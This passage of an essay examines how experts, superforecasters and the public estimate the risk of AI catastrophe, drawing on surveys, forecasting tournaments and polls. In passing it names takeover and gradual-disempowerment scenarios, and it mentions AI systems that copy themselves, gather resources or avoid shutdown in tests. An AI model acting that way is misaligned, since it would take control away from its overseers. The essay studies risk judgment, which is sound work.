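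Kulveit and colleagues give a reason people might overlook their scenario. They write that society's dependence on human work is hard to notice "because we have never seen its absence". This is close to an argument from availability, since nobody can recall an economy that did not need people. Researchers do seem to think of parts of the scenario, though. In the UCL survey, which preceded *Gradual Disempowerment*, 7.1% named jobs among their greatest worries, 3.9% the concentration of power and 3.8% inequality, but only 1.0% named disempowerment. Many could picture people losing their jobs or a few companies gaining power, but may not have connected these into one scenario that ends in catastrophe.

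They may also have considered that story and rejected it. A slow process gives people time to notice and respond, which is a good reason to think it less dangerous. Another explanation is historical. Kasirzadeh suggests that specialists in existential risk mostly studied AI systems that pursue goals, while researchers in AI ethics studied social harms, and that the two groups had different values. Each group could then have neglected the connection between the two subjects without finding it hard to imagine.

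Some definitions of catastrophe also exclude slow scenarios. Kasirzadeh quotes Toby Ord, who takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event". A survey respondent who defines the word this way will leave out gradual decline, however well they can picture it. The Forecasting Research Institute's larger catastrophe requires that over a tenth of humanity die within five years, so its estimates do not cover a future in which everyone survives but nobody has any influence. The AI Impacts question covers that future because it includes permanent disempowerment.

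Someone who reads a detailed account of gradual disempowerment could also come to overestimate its probability. Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims, each of which may seem likely. Two of the claims, about AI following bad incentives more effectively and about problems spreading between economies and governments, make the danger worse but may not be necessary for it. If each of the other four had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be 0.8⁴, or 41%. If all six were necessary, the chance would be 0.8⁶, or 26%. A reader who is persuaded by each claim could easily arrive at an estimate higher than either figure.

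People comparing scenarios can also wrongly dismiss one because another seems more dangerous. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning. Eight speakers reasoned that AI is a tool without a will of its own, so the danger to civilisation comes from human misuse rather than autonomous AI. Other speakers also feared misuse but did not think it made autonomous AI any safer. The chance of at least one of these catastrophes is at least as high as the chance of the likelier one. Someone who finds misuse easy to picture can therefore be right that it is the greater danger but wrong to ignore the rest.

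### What safety researchers found likely

In August 2020, 75 researchers who specialised in AI safety and governance judged five scenarios in a survey. The organisers had invited 135 people, mostly from leading research organisations. They asked respondents to assume that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, then to say how likely each scenario was to have been the cause. The medians were between 10% and 12.5% for all five:

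- One hostile AI system quickly becomes powerful enough to dominate the world.
- Several AI systems learn to seek influence during training and later fail catastrophically.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence.
- AI contributes to a devastating war between humans.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.

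A sixth option, "other scenarios", had a median of 20%, which is surprising because people usually give too little weight to whatever a list leaves out. Some respondents described their scenarios, most of which had no public write-up at the time. At least some specialists knew that the published scenarios were incomplete, though taking part in a survey about neglected scenarios may have encouraged them to think so.

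The means for all six options fell between 15% and 25%, not far from the 16.7% that an even split would give. They were similar because strong disagreements cancelled out. 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less, and every option had at least one supporter who gave it 70% or more. Respondents were also not very sure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (random) to 6 (certain).

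Most respondents (69%) had become less convinced of the first scenario since they entered the field. Researchers had developed most of the alternatives in only about the previous four years. If people judge a scenario partly by how easily they can think of others, the new scenarios should lower their estimate of the first. But people who simply learned about better explanations would also lower their estimate. Some may have thought that another catastrophe would happen first.

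There seems to be no recent survey with the same questions. The nearest equivalent is from February 2026, when 59 people at a meeting of existential risk specialists answered questions about both danger and priorities. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Forty-three of them wanted the field to work more on the danger of people using AI to seize power, such as by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, the respondents leaned very slightly towards less work on takeover by AI itself.

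These answers concern where to put extra effort, so they are poor evidence of which scenario the group found more likely. A specialist may think AI takeover is the greatest danger and still prefer to fund something that gets less attention. One critic complained that the organisers had selected people with similar views and given them widely read memos about human takeovers. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos or had formed their views long before. If the memos did influence the answers, it could have been by making the scenario more available or by giving good arguments for it.

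This evidence shows that experts pay more attention to some scenarios than to others, and that the scenarios they focus on vary with the group and the question, but not that this makes anyone's probability estimates wrong. To test whether attention distorts estimates, researchers would have to change which scenarios people think about without giving them any relevant information, and see whether their estimates change.

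### Does knowing the arguments explain concern?

The closest thing to such an experiment among AI experts is a small survey of 111 people, mostly academics, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Each participant read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Two were warnings by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy, one was a vivid account of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and one was a news article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements, including one about whether people exaggerate the risk of catastrophe from AI.

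Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the vivid account produced much the same response as the news article. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text. With groups that small, comparing final ratings could reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's ratings before and after is more sensitive, but could still have missed a modest effect. Participants also gave no probabilities. One dismissed a text as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", which suggests that a vivid story can make some experts more suspicious.

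Field found a clearer pattern in how familiar participants said they were with AI safety terms. One term was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to protect themselves and gain resources. Only 21% said they knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) People who knew the term better were less likely to think that others exaggerate catastrophic risk (correlation −0.23).

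Answers also differed by whether respondents knew the term "scalable oversight", which means ways to supervise AI systems that become more capable than people. Of those who knew it, 15% agreed that we can always switch off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field thinks such results suggest that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

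The link is weak, and a small group could have produced it. A correlation of −0.23 means that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Around 9% of the participants were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme where Field did the study. On the five-point scale, their average agreement that people exaggerate the risk was 1.57, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. That puts them about 1.5 standard deviations below everyone else. Suppose they were also two standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence. Even if the two things were unrelated among all other participants, the overall correlation would be about

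0.09 × 0.91 × 2 × (−1.5) ≈ −0.25

The familiarity gap in this calculation is a guess, but the calculation shows that the result could come from eight or ten people whose job is to know these terms and who chose that job because they were worried. Repeating the analysis without them would test this. AI Impacts reports that in its much larger survey, researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities than those who had thought less. That also suggests, at most, a modest link between knowledge and concern.

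Even a strong correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and worrying about AI would fit two opposite explanations. An engineer who has never heard of instrumental convergence may think AI is safe because she cannot see why a machine would resist being switched off. Learning the argument would then correct a failure of imagination. But the argument also makes takeover stories easy to invent, because it gives an AI with almost any goal a motive to protect itself. If she judges the danger by how easily such stories come to mind, her estimate could rise too far.

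Researchers could separate these explanations by teaching the argument to a randomly chosen group of engineers and giving another group an equally vivid story without the argument. Both groups would then estimate the chance of catastrophe and predict the results of unpublished safety experiments, such as how often an AI system in a test environment tries to avoid shutdown. If the engineers who learned the argument became more worried and also predicted the experiments better, they probably learned something true about AI. If both groups became equally worried and neither predicted any better, the vivid scenario would be the more likely cause.

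## Why specialists and superforecasters disagree

If vivid scenarios inflate estimates of AI catastrophe, they should inflate those of AI risk specialists most, because specialists work with such scenarios every day. If people underrate dangers they cannot picture, generalists who seldom think about AI should underestimate the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice asked specialists and generalists to debate the risk at length, and both times their estimates were still far apart at the end.

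### Four months of debate in 2022

The 169 participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament first made forecasts alone, then argued in teams, then revised their answers after seeing other teams' predictions. They earned rewards for predicting one another's answers about years after 2030 and could win prizes for written explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

About 30 of the tournament's 89 experts specialised in AI. The table shows the medians Hadshar reports for these specialists and for the superforecasters, and how many times higher the specialists' median was.

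| Event caused by AI | Deadline | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

Most of the gap for extinction by 2100 is already there for the smaller catastrophe. Dividing one median by the other suggests that superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe about an 18% chance of ending in extinction, and experts about 25%. They disagreed mainly about whether AI would kill hundreds of millions of people at all. (In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger at one point gives 6% and 1% as the estimates for extinction by AI, but those are the medians for extinction from all causes.)

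The groups were closer on how to allocate resources. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among existential risks, both gave AI the largest share.

The debate changed few minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically. It is less puzzling if they were looking for support for what they already believed, which is easier when no result is likely to prove them wrong.

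The debate may also have been poor. Peter McCluskey, who took part, thought the organisers had spread it too thinly over 59 questions. Another participant remembered a forecaster who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement put the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters.

### A second attempt with 22 people

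In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer participants and gave them more help. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the two groups of 11 people they recruited. The sceptics had given extinction by AI less than a 1% chance in the tournament, and nine of them were superforecasters. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the team expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years that left fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

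The organisers asked the sceptics to read a series of essays on AI risk, and most sceptics also questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

After all this, the sceptics' median had moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Even the concerned group's drop had little to do with the sceptics. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments or the public had begun to take AI risk seriously.

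The two final medians differ by a factor of about 167, so whatever probability the evidence supports, at least one of them must be wrong by a factor of about 13 (√167) or more.

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

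That sounds feeble, but a sceptic's low estimate limits how far she can expect to move. If C is the evaluators' warning and U is an existential catastrophe, then

P(C) × P(U | C) ≤ P(U) = 0.1%

A sceptic whose estimate would rise from 0.1% to above 1% after the warning must give the warning less than a 10% chance. According to Karger, the sceptics gave it about a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%.

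### When the event is no longer the end of humanity

Sceptics often argued that killing everyone is extremely hard because some people live in very remote places. If that were their main reason, they should have been far more worried about a disaster with many survivors than about extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this by asking how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The sceptics' median estimate was only 1%, while the concerned group's was 32%.

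The institute describes these forecasts as closer together. The ratio between the groups did fall, from about 167 to 32, but the gap in percentage points grew from 20 to 31. The difficulty of killing the last survivors explains a factor of about five in the original disagreement, and something else must explain the remaining factor of 32.

The groups came closest on a question about whether AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population, or very low human well-being within the next thousand years. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median sceptic gave a 30% chance that at least one of these would happen, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. Rodriguez concluded that the sceptics mainly expect things to take longer to go wrong.

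The longer time horizon alone cannot explain the sceptics' 30%. If their 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2100 reflected a constant yearly hazard, the total would reach only about 12% over a thousand years. They may expect the hazard to rise, since their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, against 2045 for the concerned group. But the question also counted misery without mass death, and it listed several outcomes separately, which tends to raise the total (the unpacking effect), so the agreement between the two groups may partly result from how the question was posed.

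### Specialists may overrate the scenarios they study

People who find stories of AI takeover convincing are more likely to make a career of studying them. They then spend their days filling in the details and discussing them with colleagues who made the same choice. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One sceptic in the 2023 project complained that the other side worked "in silos that lack ideological diversity".

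A detailed story can seem likely even when each of its steps is doubtful. Suppose an AI catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, and each has a 25% chance of happening if the earlier ones have. The chance that all five happen is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%, which was the median sceptic's initial estimate of the risk. A specialist who has rehearsed the sequence many times may no longer notice how many doubtful steps it contains.

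Specialists also get little feedback that could correct them. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out that forecasters of existential risk learn slowly how accurate they were and have few good proxies for the final outcome.

Some direct evidence of a distorted view comes from Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, who found that strong believers in AI risk expected other people's long-range forecasts to be higher than they were. Anyone who spends most of their time among worried people could make this mistake. But a person can misjudge other people's opinions and still be right about AI.

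Earlier published estimates may also have influenced the experts. A reader of Hadshar's summary noticed that the tournament's background material listed seven such estimates, four of them exactly 5%. The superforecasters had the same list and gave much lower figures, so if the list drew people towards 5%, it affected the experts more.

### Generalists may miss what has never happened

Superforecasters usually start with how often similar events have happened. This works well for elections and wars. In one large competition that compared superforecasters with other participants, questions stayed open for 214 days on average. But for a danger with no precedent, the method gives a probability near zero unless the forecaster finds a good reason to raise it. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the sceptics tended to assume the world changes slowly.

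The concerned group relied on a different historical pattern, in which the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones. Many large mammals, for example, died out when humans spread across the world. The groups disagree about whether this pattern or the slow pace of most technological change is the better guide to AI, and counting more past cases of either will not settle the disagreement.

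The sceptics also gave little weight to theoretical arguments and wanted real demonstrations of danger. That is a sensible rule in most fields, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. It could fail badly here if the first convincing demonstration is the catastrophe itself. Some sceptics also thought there were too few plausible ways to kill everyone. Other forecasters in the tournament replied that an advanced AI could invent technologies nobody has thought of yet. A forecaster who counts only the methods she can picture will leave these out.

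Survival can also depend on a chain of events, and one member of the concerned group argued that it requires many things to go right. If humanity needs five safeguards to hold, and each has a 95% chance of holding given that the earlier ones did, the chance that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or 77%. That leaves a 23% chance of catastrophe, close to the concerned group's estimate. A reader of the institute's summary noticed that the sceptics left this argument out when they listed the other side's best arguments, although they summarised the rest well.

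Each side therefore broke a different event into steps. People tend to give each step a middling probability, so whichever event they break up seems unlikely. The two calculations can agree only if their probabilities change. For example, if each safeguard had a 99.9% chance of holding, the chance of catastrophe would be 0.5%.

The reliability of such safeguards depends partly on how well people and institutions respond to danger. *Why They Disagree* finds that public arguments about AI risk are less about moral values than about how limited human rationality is. That fits the 2023 project, where the groups differed in how well they expected society to deal with advanced AI. Someone could therefore reach a high or low estimate from their general view of human competence, without any vivid picture of AI.

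A simple experiment could measure how much the choice of chain matters. Researchers could randomly assign half of each group to list what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, and the other half to list what must go right to prevent one. If listing safeguards sharply raised the sceptics' estimates, their low figures would partly reflect which event they had broken into steps. If listing the steps to catastrophe sharply lowered concerned people's estimates, that would suggest the same about their high figures.

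### What the other forecasts suggest

Participants who gave high probabilities for AI risk also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and biological threats. Vivid stories about AI would not easily explain this on their own. Some correlation is sensible, because AI could make biological weapons easier to build. But the pattern could also reflect a general belief that the world is fragile, or a habit of writing 5% where someone else would write 0.1%. Such a habit is hard to dismiss as an explanation, because the public's answers changed drastically when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages.

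Nuclear war is a useful comparison because everybody can picture it. The institute found that experts and superforecasters differed most on AI and least on nuclear war, but it measured the gap in percentage points. For extinction by 2100, a reader of the announcement cites 0.55% from the nuclear experts, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. The ratio for AI is nearly the same. A large relative gap can evidently arise even when the danger is easy to imagine, which weakens the idea that superforecasters' estimates for AI are low mainly because AI is new. The similar ratios are still compatible with specialists of every kind overrating the danger they study.

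The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, and among the top fifth of AI experts it was 0.24%. Hadshar notes that people with this skill also tend to be accurate about the near future, though nobody knows whether that extends to 2100.

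This evidence is weaker than it looks. The top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters did better than experts overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known. The two groups predicted experts about equally well. A person with an unusually high estimate may also expect others to share it, and would then score badly even if the estimate were correct.

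On near-term questions there was much less to argue about. Participants who were most and least worried about AI agreed closely on 45 short-run indicators, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts only for the distant future. Perhaps their judgment becomes less disciplined where nobody can check it. But people who expect AI to become dangerous only once it is far more capable than humans would give the same pattern of answers without any bias. (For extinction itself the ratio between the groups was largest in 2030, but both gave it such a tiny chance that the difference has little practical meaning.)

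The way the institute chose participants also limits what we can infer from their reluctance to change their minds. It selected the 2023 sceptics because they had already rejected high estimates after months of exposure to the arguments for them. One participant in the online discussion replied that the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, whom the institute had not selected for their views on AI, had hardly changed their estimates either. That is a fair answer for the sceptics, but the expert sample is harder to defend, because experts willing to spend months debating AI catastrophe without dropping out may be unusually worried even for their field.

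### AI milestones that came sooner than expected

The tournament also asked about nearer events whose outcomes are now known. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI actually achieved on three benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems), and to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, the month it did so.

| Achievement | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
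|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, and the institute summarises the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The median superforecaster expected the Olympiad gold in 2035 and the median expert in 2030.

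Multiplying each group's four probabilities gives about 0.2% for the experts and 0.003% for the superforecasters, so the experts' forecasts fit what happened about 65 times better. This calculation treats the four results as independent, which they are not, because the same advances in language models led to all of them. If they amount to a single surprise, the experts' advantage is only a factor of two to four.

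Experts had no such advantage on other topics. They expected the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to fall to $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it was $7.50. Experts were also less accurate about how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. Specialists in both AI and climate technology expected faster change than superforecasters did, which made their errors smaller than superforecasters' in AI but larger in climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither typical superforecasters nor typical experts beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

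The experts did not have an advantage on every question about AI either. According to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, superforecasters expected spending on the largest AI training runs to grow by 6% to 11% a year, and the tournament's experts, including those outside AI, expected 6% to 20%. The research group Epoch used 34% to 91%. Even at 34%, spending would grow almost 19-fold in ten years, compared with about sixfold at 20%.

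### Why faster progress does not settle the risk

A forecaster can underrate AI progress and still be right that AI is unlikely to kill everyone. Leaving aside extinction caused by less advanced systems, the estimate has two parts:

P(extinction by AI) = P(advanced AI) × P(extinction by AI | advanced AI)

The Olympiad result bears mostly on when advanced AI will arrive. Superforecasters gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 13% chance of existing by 2070, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. That may well be much too low, but when the institute told them to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median probability of extinction by 2100 was still only 1%, against 6% for the AI experts.

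The institute presents that 1% as more than four times the superforecasters' ordinary estimate for AI (0.225% among those who answered the later survey). But the question, as Hadshar quotes it, is about human extinction and does not name AI as the cause. Superforecasters had given extinction from all causes a 1% chance in the main tournament, so the assumption may have changed their estimates much less than the comparison suggests.

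The 2023 project separates the two parts more clearly. Its sceptics and its concerned participants gave similar chances, 90% and 88%, that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100. Yet their estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of 167. Learning that such AI was certain would raise the sceptics' estimate only from 0.12% to about 0.13%, even if they saw no danger from less capable AI.

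Superforecasters may have failed to foresee what language models would do because nothing like it had happened before, and they may be underestimating the risk of catastrophe for the same reason. If so, we would expect the less accurate forecasters to give lower estimates of long-term risk, but the institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and those estimates. This is a weak test, because the accuracy scores also covered climate, weapons and other subjects. A separate score for the AI questions would be more informative.

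Superforecasters sometimes expect change from AI sooner than experts do. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* recounts that in a later survey by the institute, superforecasters expected AI to overtake top human forecasters sooner than any other group did, with a median date of 2028 against 2030 for experts. On the institute's 2026 panel, the median superforecaster also gave a slightly higher chance than the median expert to a disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters seem willing to forecast rapid change, and harm, when they can see how it would follow from things that already exist.

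More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. If he does, the experts will again have been closer about progress, but it would still be unclear whether such a system would try to kill people and whether anyone could stop it.

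## How the public judges AI catastrophe, before and after discussion

People who have spent months debating AI have plenty of scenarios in mind, but most of the public haven't had those debates, and few mention AI when asked what could end humanity. In the summer of 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Britain to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. After weighting the answers to match the population, it estimated that 58% of Britons would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics, 25% cosmic events such as asteroid strikes, and only 9% AI. When the Existential Risk Observatory had earlier asked a similar question, about 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI.

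Nearly three times as many Britons named a cosmic event as named AI, although Toby Ord estimates that the risk from asteroids and comets is tiny. One would expect this if people list the dangers they can picture. Some may have thought of AI and dismissed it, but they would rank it below an asteroid only if they thought it extremely safe.

### Asking about AI directly

Far more people express worry about AI when a pollster asks about it directly. In 2023 the polling company YouGov asked Britons to choose up to three possible causes of extinction from a list, and about 17% chose AI. YouGov has also asked Britons how concerned they are that AI could eventually threaten humanity, without mentioning any other danger.

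| What the survey asked Britons to do | Result |
|---|---|
| List three likely causes of extinction | 9% named AI |
| Choose up to three causes from a list | About 17% chose AI |
| Say how concerned they were that AI could eventually threaten humanity | 75% were very or somewhat concerned |

The surveys took place at different times, so some of the differences may reflect real changes in opinion. But the list probably did make people more likely to name AI. Rethink Priorities notes that people chose only about two items from YouGov's list, whereas most people who wrote their own answers gave three. A typical danger should therefore have been named by fewer people when they chose from the list. This was true of climate change, which 38% chose from the list and 58% wrote in. AI's share of all answers, however, was higher with the list, at 8.5% (17 in 200) compared with about 3% (9 in 300) when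 people wrote their own.

Rethink Priorities suggests two reasons. People may not think of AI until they see it on a list, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but worry about looking silly until they see from a list that it is an acceptable answer. Only the first reason involves availability.

American polls show similar majorities. In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 adults told Yahoo News and YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

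Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That is fair if "a risk" means any chance at all. But concern depends on an outcome's severity as well as its likelihood, so a parent who gives extinction one chance in a thousand may still be very concerned. The words "could potentially threaten" also cover unlikely outcomes. The answers therefore cannot show whether a typical American thinks the probability is 0.1% or 30%.

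Asking about likelihood in words is only a little better, because one person's "somewhat likely" may be 10% and another's 60%. Asking for numbers brings other problems. In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, the median probability of extinction caused by AI before 2100 was about 15%, but the most common answer was around 1%. Answers also depend heavily on the response format. Polls are therefore more useful for tracking changes in the answers to one question than for finding the probability people have in mind.

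Voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction do not always make it a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026. Some 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. Only about 2% thought extinction likely and also put AI in their top two, so most of the voters who prioritised AI seem to have had other reasons.

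The title overstates the result, since a person can care about something outside their top two. Voters may also expect extinction to be centuries away or doubt that politicians can prevent it. But the result resembles Coleman and colleagues' finding that Americans ranked preventing extinction below healthcare and poverty. It makes it hard to believe that people who call extinction likely have thought through what it would mean for eight billion people.

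### How repetition can make a danger seem likelier

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how public fear can reinforce itself. A dramatic report makes a danger easy to recall, so people think it more likely and talk about it more. This leads to more coverage, which makes the danger even easier to recall. They argued, for example, that alarm over Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built around a chemical waste dump, went far beyond the evidence of harm.

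Two kinds of social influence keep an availability cascade going. People who know little about a danger take other people's fear as evidence that it is real. People also say what they expect others to approve of, whatever they privately believe. This second influence can suppress talk of a danger as well as spread it. If Britons left AI off their lists for fear of looking silly, each person's silence made it harder for the next to mention AI.

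A cascade can therefore raise or lower public estimates, and the resulting estimates can be accurate, since early warnings about a real danger would spread in the same way. To show that a cascade has biased people's judgment, one would need evidence that their estimates rose by more than the information in the warnings justified.

Earlier warnings about AI seem to have changed opinion. In 2016 only 5% of Britons picked AI from the list of causes of extinction. YouGov (2023) reported a sudden ten-point increase after ChatGPT became popular and senior figures in AI signed a public statement about extinction. Yet YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported that when the British government hosted an AI safety summit later that year, only 18% said their first thought about AI concerned humanity's survival. Half thought first of its effects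 on everyday life, such as jobs. These figures had hardly changed since YouGov last asked, so further warnings had not made extinction most people's first thought about AI.

In a 2023 YouGov poll, 46% of US adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. By late 2024 the figure had fallen to 36%, MarketingProfs reports. The drop is too large to be due to chance. It fits the idea that worry fades when a subject leaves the headlines, but two years of using chatbots without a disaster may also have reassured people.

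YouGov (2025) found that concern rose again after this fall, from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June, more than a year before Hubinger's post. The shares who were very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology, lost creativity and less face-to-face contact also grew by about five points each. People may have become more uneasy about AI in general without learning anything new about extinction. But workers' fear of losing their own jobs to AI stayed about the same.

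### Did the September 2026 warnings change opinion?

Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate reached an audience large enough to start a cascade. Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico in mid-September, days after Coxon resigned. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk.

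This result doesn't show that alarm had more than doubled since June, when 27% of voters called extinction likely. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance could call the risk moderate in one poll and say that extinction is unlikely in the other. The public's agreement with such warnings was also not new, as SmarterArticles observes. Eleven months earlier, the Yahoo survey had already found that a majority thought AI was likely to destroy humanity.

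The best comparison comes from Quinnipiac, which used the same wording each time to ask Americans whether AI would do more harm or more good in their day-to-day lives. Roser reports that in March 2026, 55% said more harm and 34% said more good. At the end of September, Quinnipiac University Poll found 53% and 34%. The two-point drop could easily be chance, and the results make a large rise in pessimism unlikely. But the question is about daily life, and a person could become much more afraid of extinction while still finding AI useful at work.

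In the Pew Research Center's (2026) longer series on the use of AI in daily life, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then stayed between 50% and 52% up to June 2026. This measure of general worry should have kept rising if each year's coverage had added to people's fear.

Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll of 18 to 21 September 2026. If hearing about a danger more often were enough to raise concern, conservatives'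 concern should have grown too, unless they heard much less about it.

Kuran and Sunstein could reply that people seek approval from their own side, and that President Trump had dismissed the fears while prominent Democrats and independents had not. That is plausible, but a cascade could then explain rising concern, steady concern or a split between the parties, so polls alone are a weak test of the theory.

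Sampling also matters. YouGov polls people who sign up to take surveys. Roser excludes such polls and cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, whereas Pew found 3% with a randomly recruited panel. Careless or insincere answers could similarly inflate the share who call human extinction almost certain. Quinnipiac dialled random telephone numbers, so its 73% does not have this problem.

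### New testimony and mere repetition

A reader who became more worried about AI in September 2026 may have been reasonable. Axios describes the reaction as coming from millions of people who had just discovered that leading researchers discuss the odds of extinction. Specialists had known this for years, but it was new evidence for someone who had assumed that such fears came only from films.

Suppose that a reader starts with a 5% probability of extinction, which is odds of 1 to 19. She thinks that a sincere warning from an expert is twice as likely if AI is going to cause extinction as if it is not. After k independent warnings, her odds should be

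odds = (1/19) × 2ᵏ

One warning raises her estimate to 9.5%, and three raise it to 30%. If she then sees the first warning ten more times, k does not change and neither should her estimate. If she mistakes ten posts about one warning for ten separate warnings, her estimate will rise to 98%.

Few warnings are fully independent. Coxon and Hubinger worked at the same company and had probably read many of the same arguments, so their warnings together should count as more than one but fewer than two. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, later wrote that humanity would permanently lose control of superintelligence without better alignment, and that most people could then die. His warning came from a different company, but he also belongs to the small community of researchers who have debated these scenarios for years. The news coverage also repeated older estimates from Geoffrey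 Hinton and Elon Musk, which were new evidence only for readers who had not heard them.

The sincerity of a warning matters as much as its independence. The Express Tribune reports that about half of the respondents in the Politico poll thought AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Someone who thinks a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real should not change her estimate because of it. Coxon's warning is harder to dismiss as marketing, because resigning would be a large sacrifice to make just to advertise a former employer.

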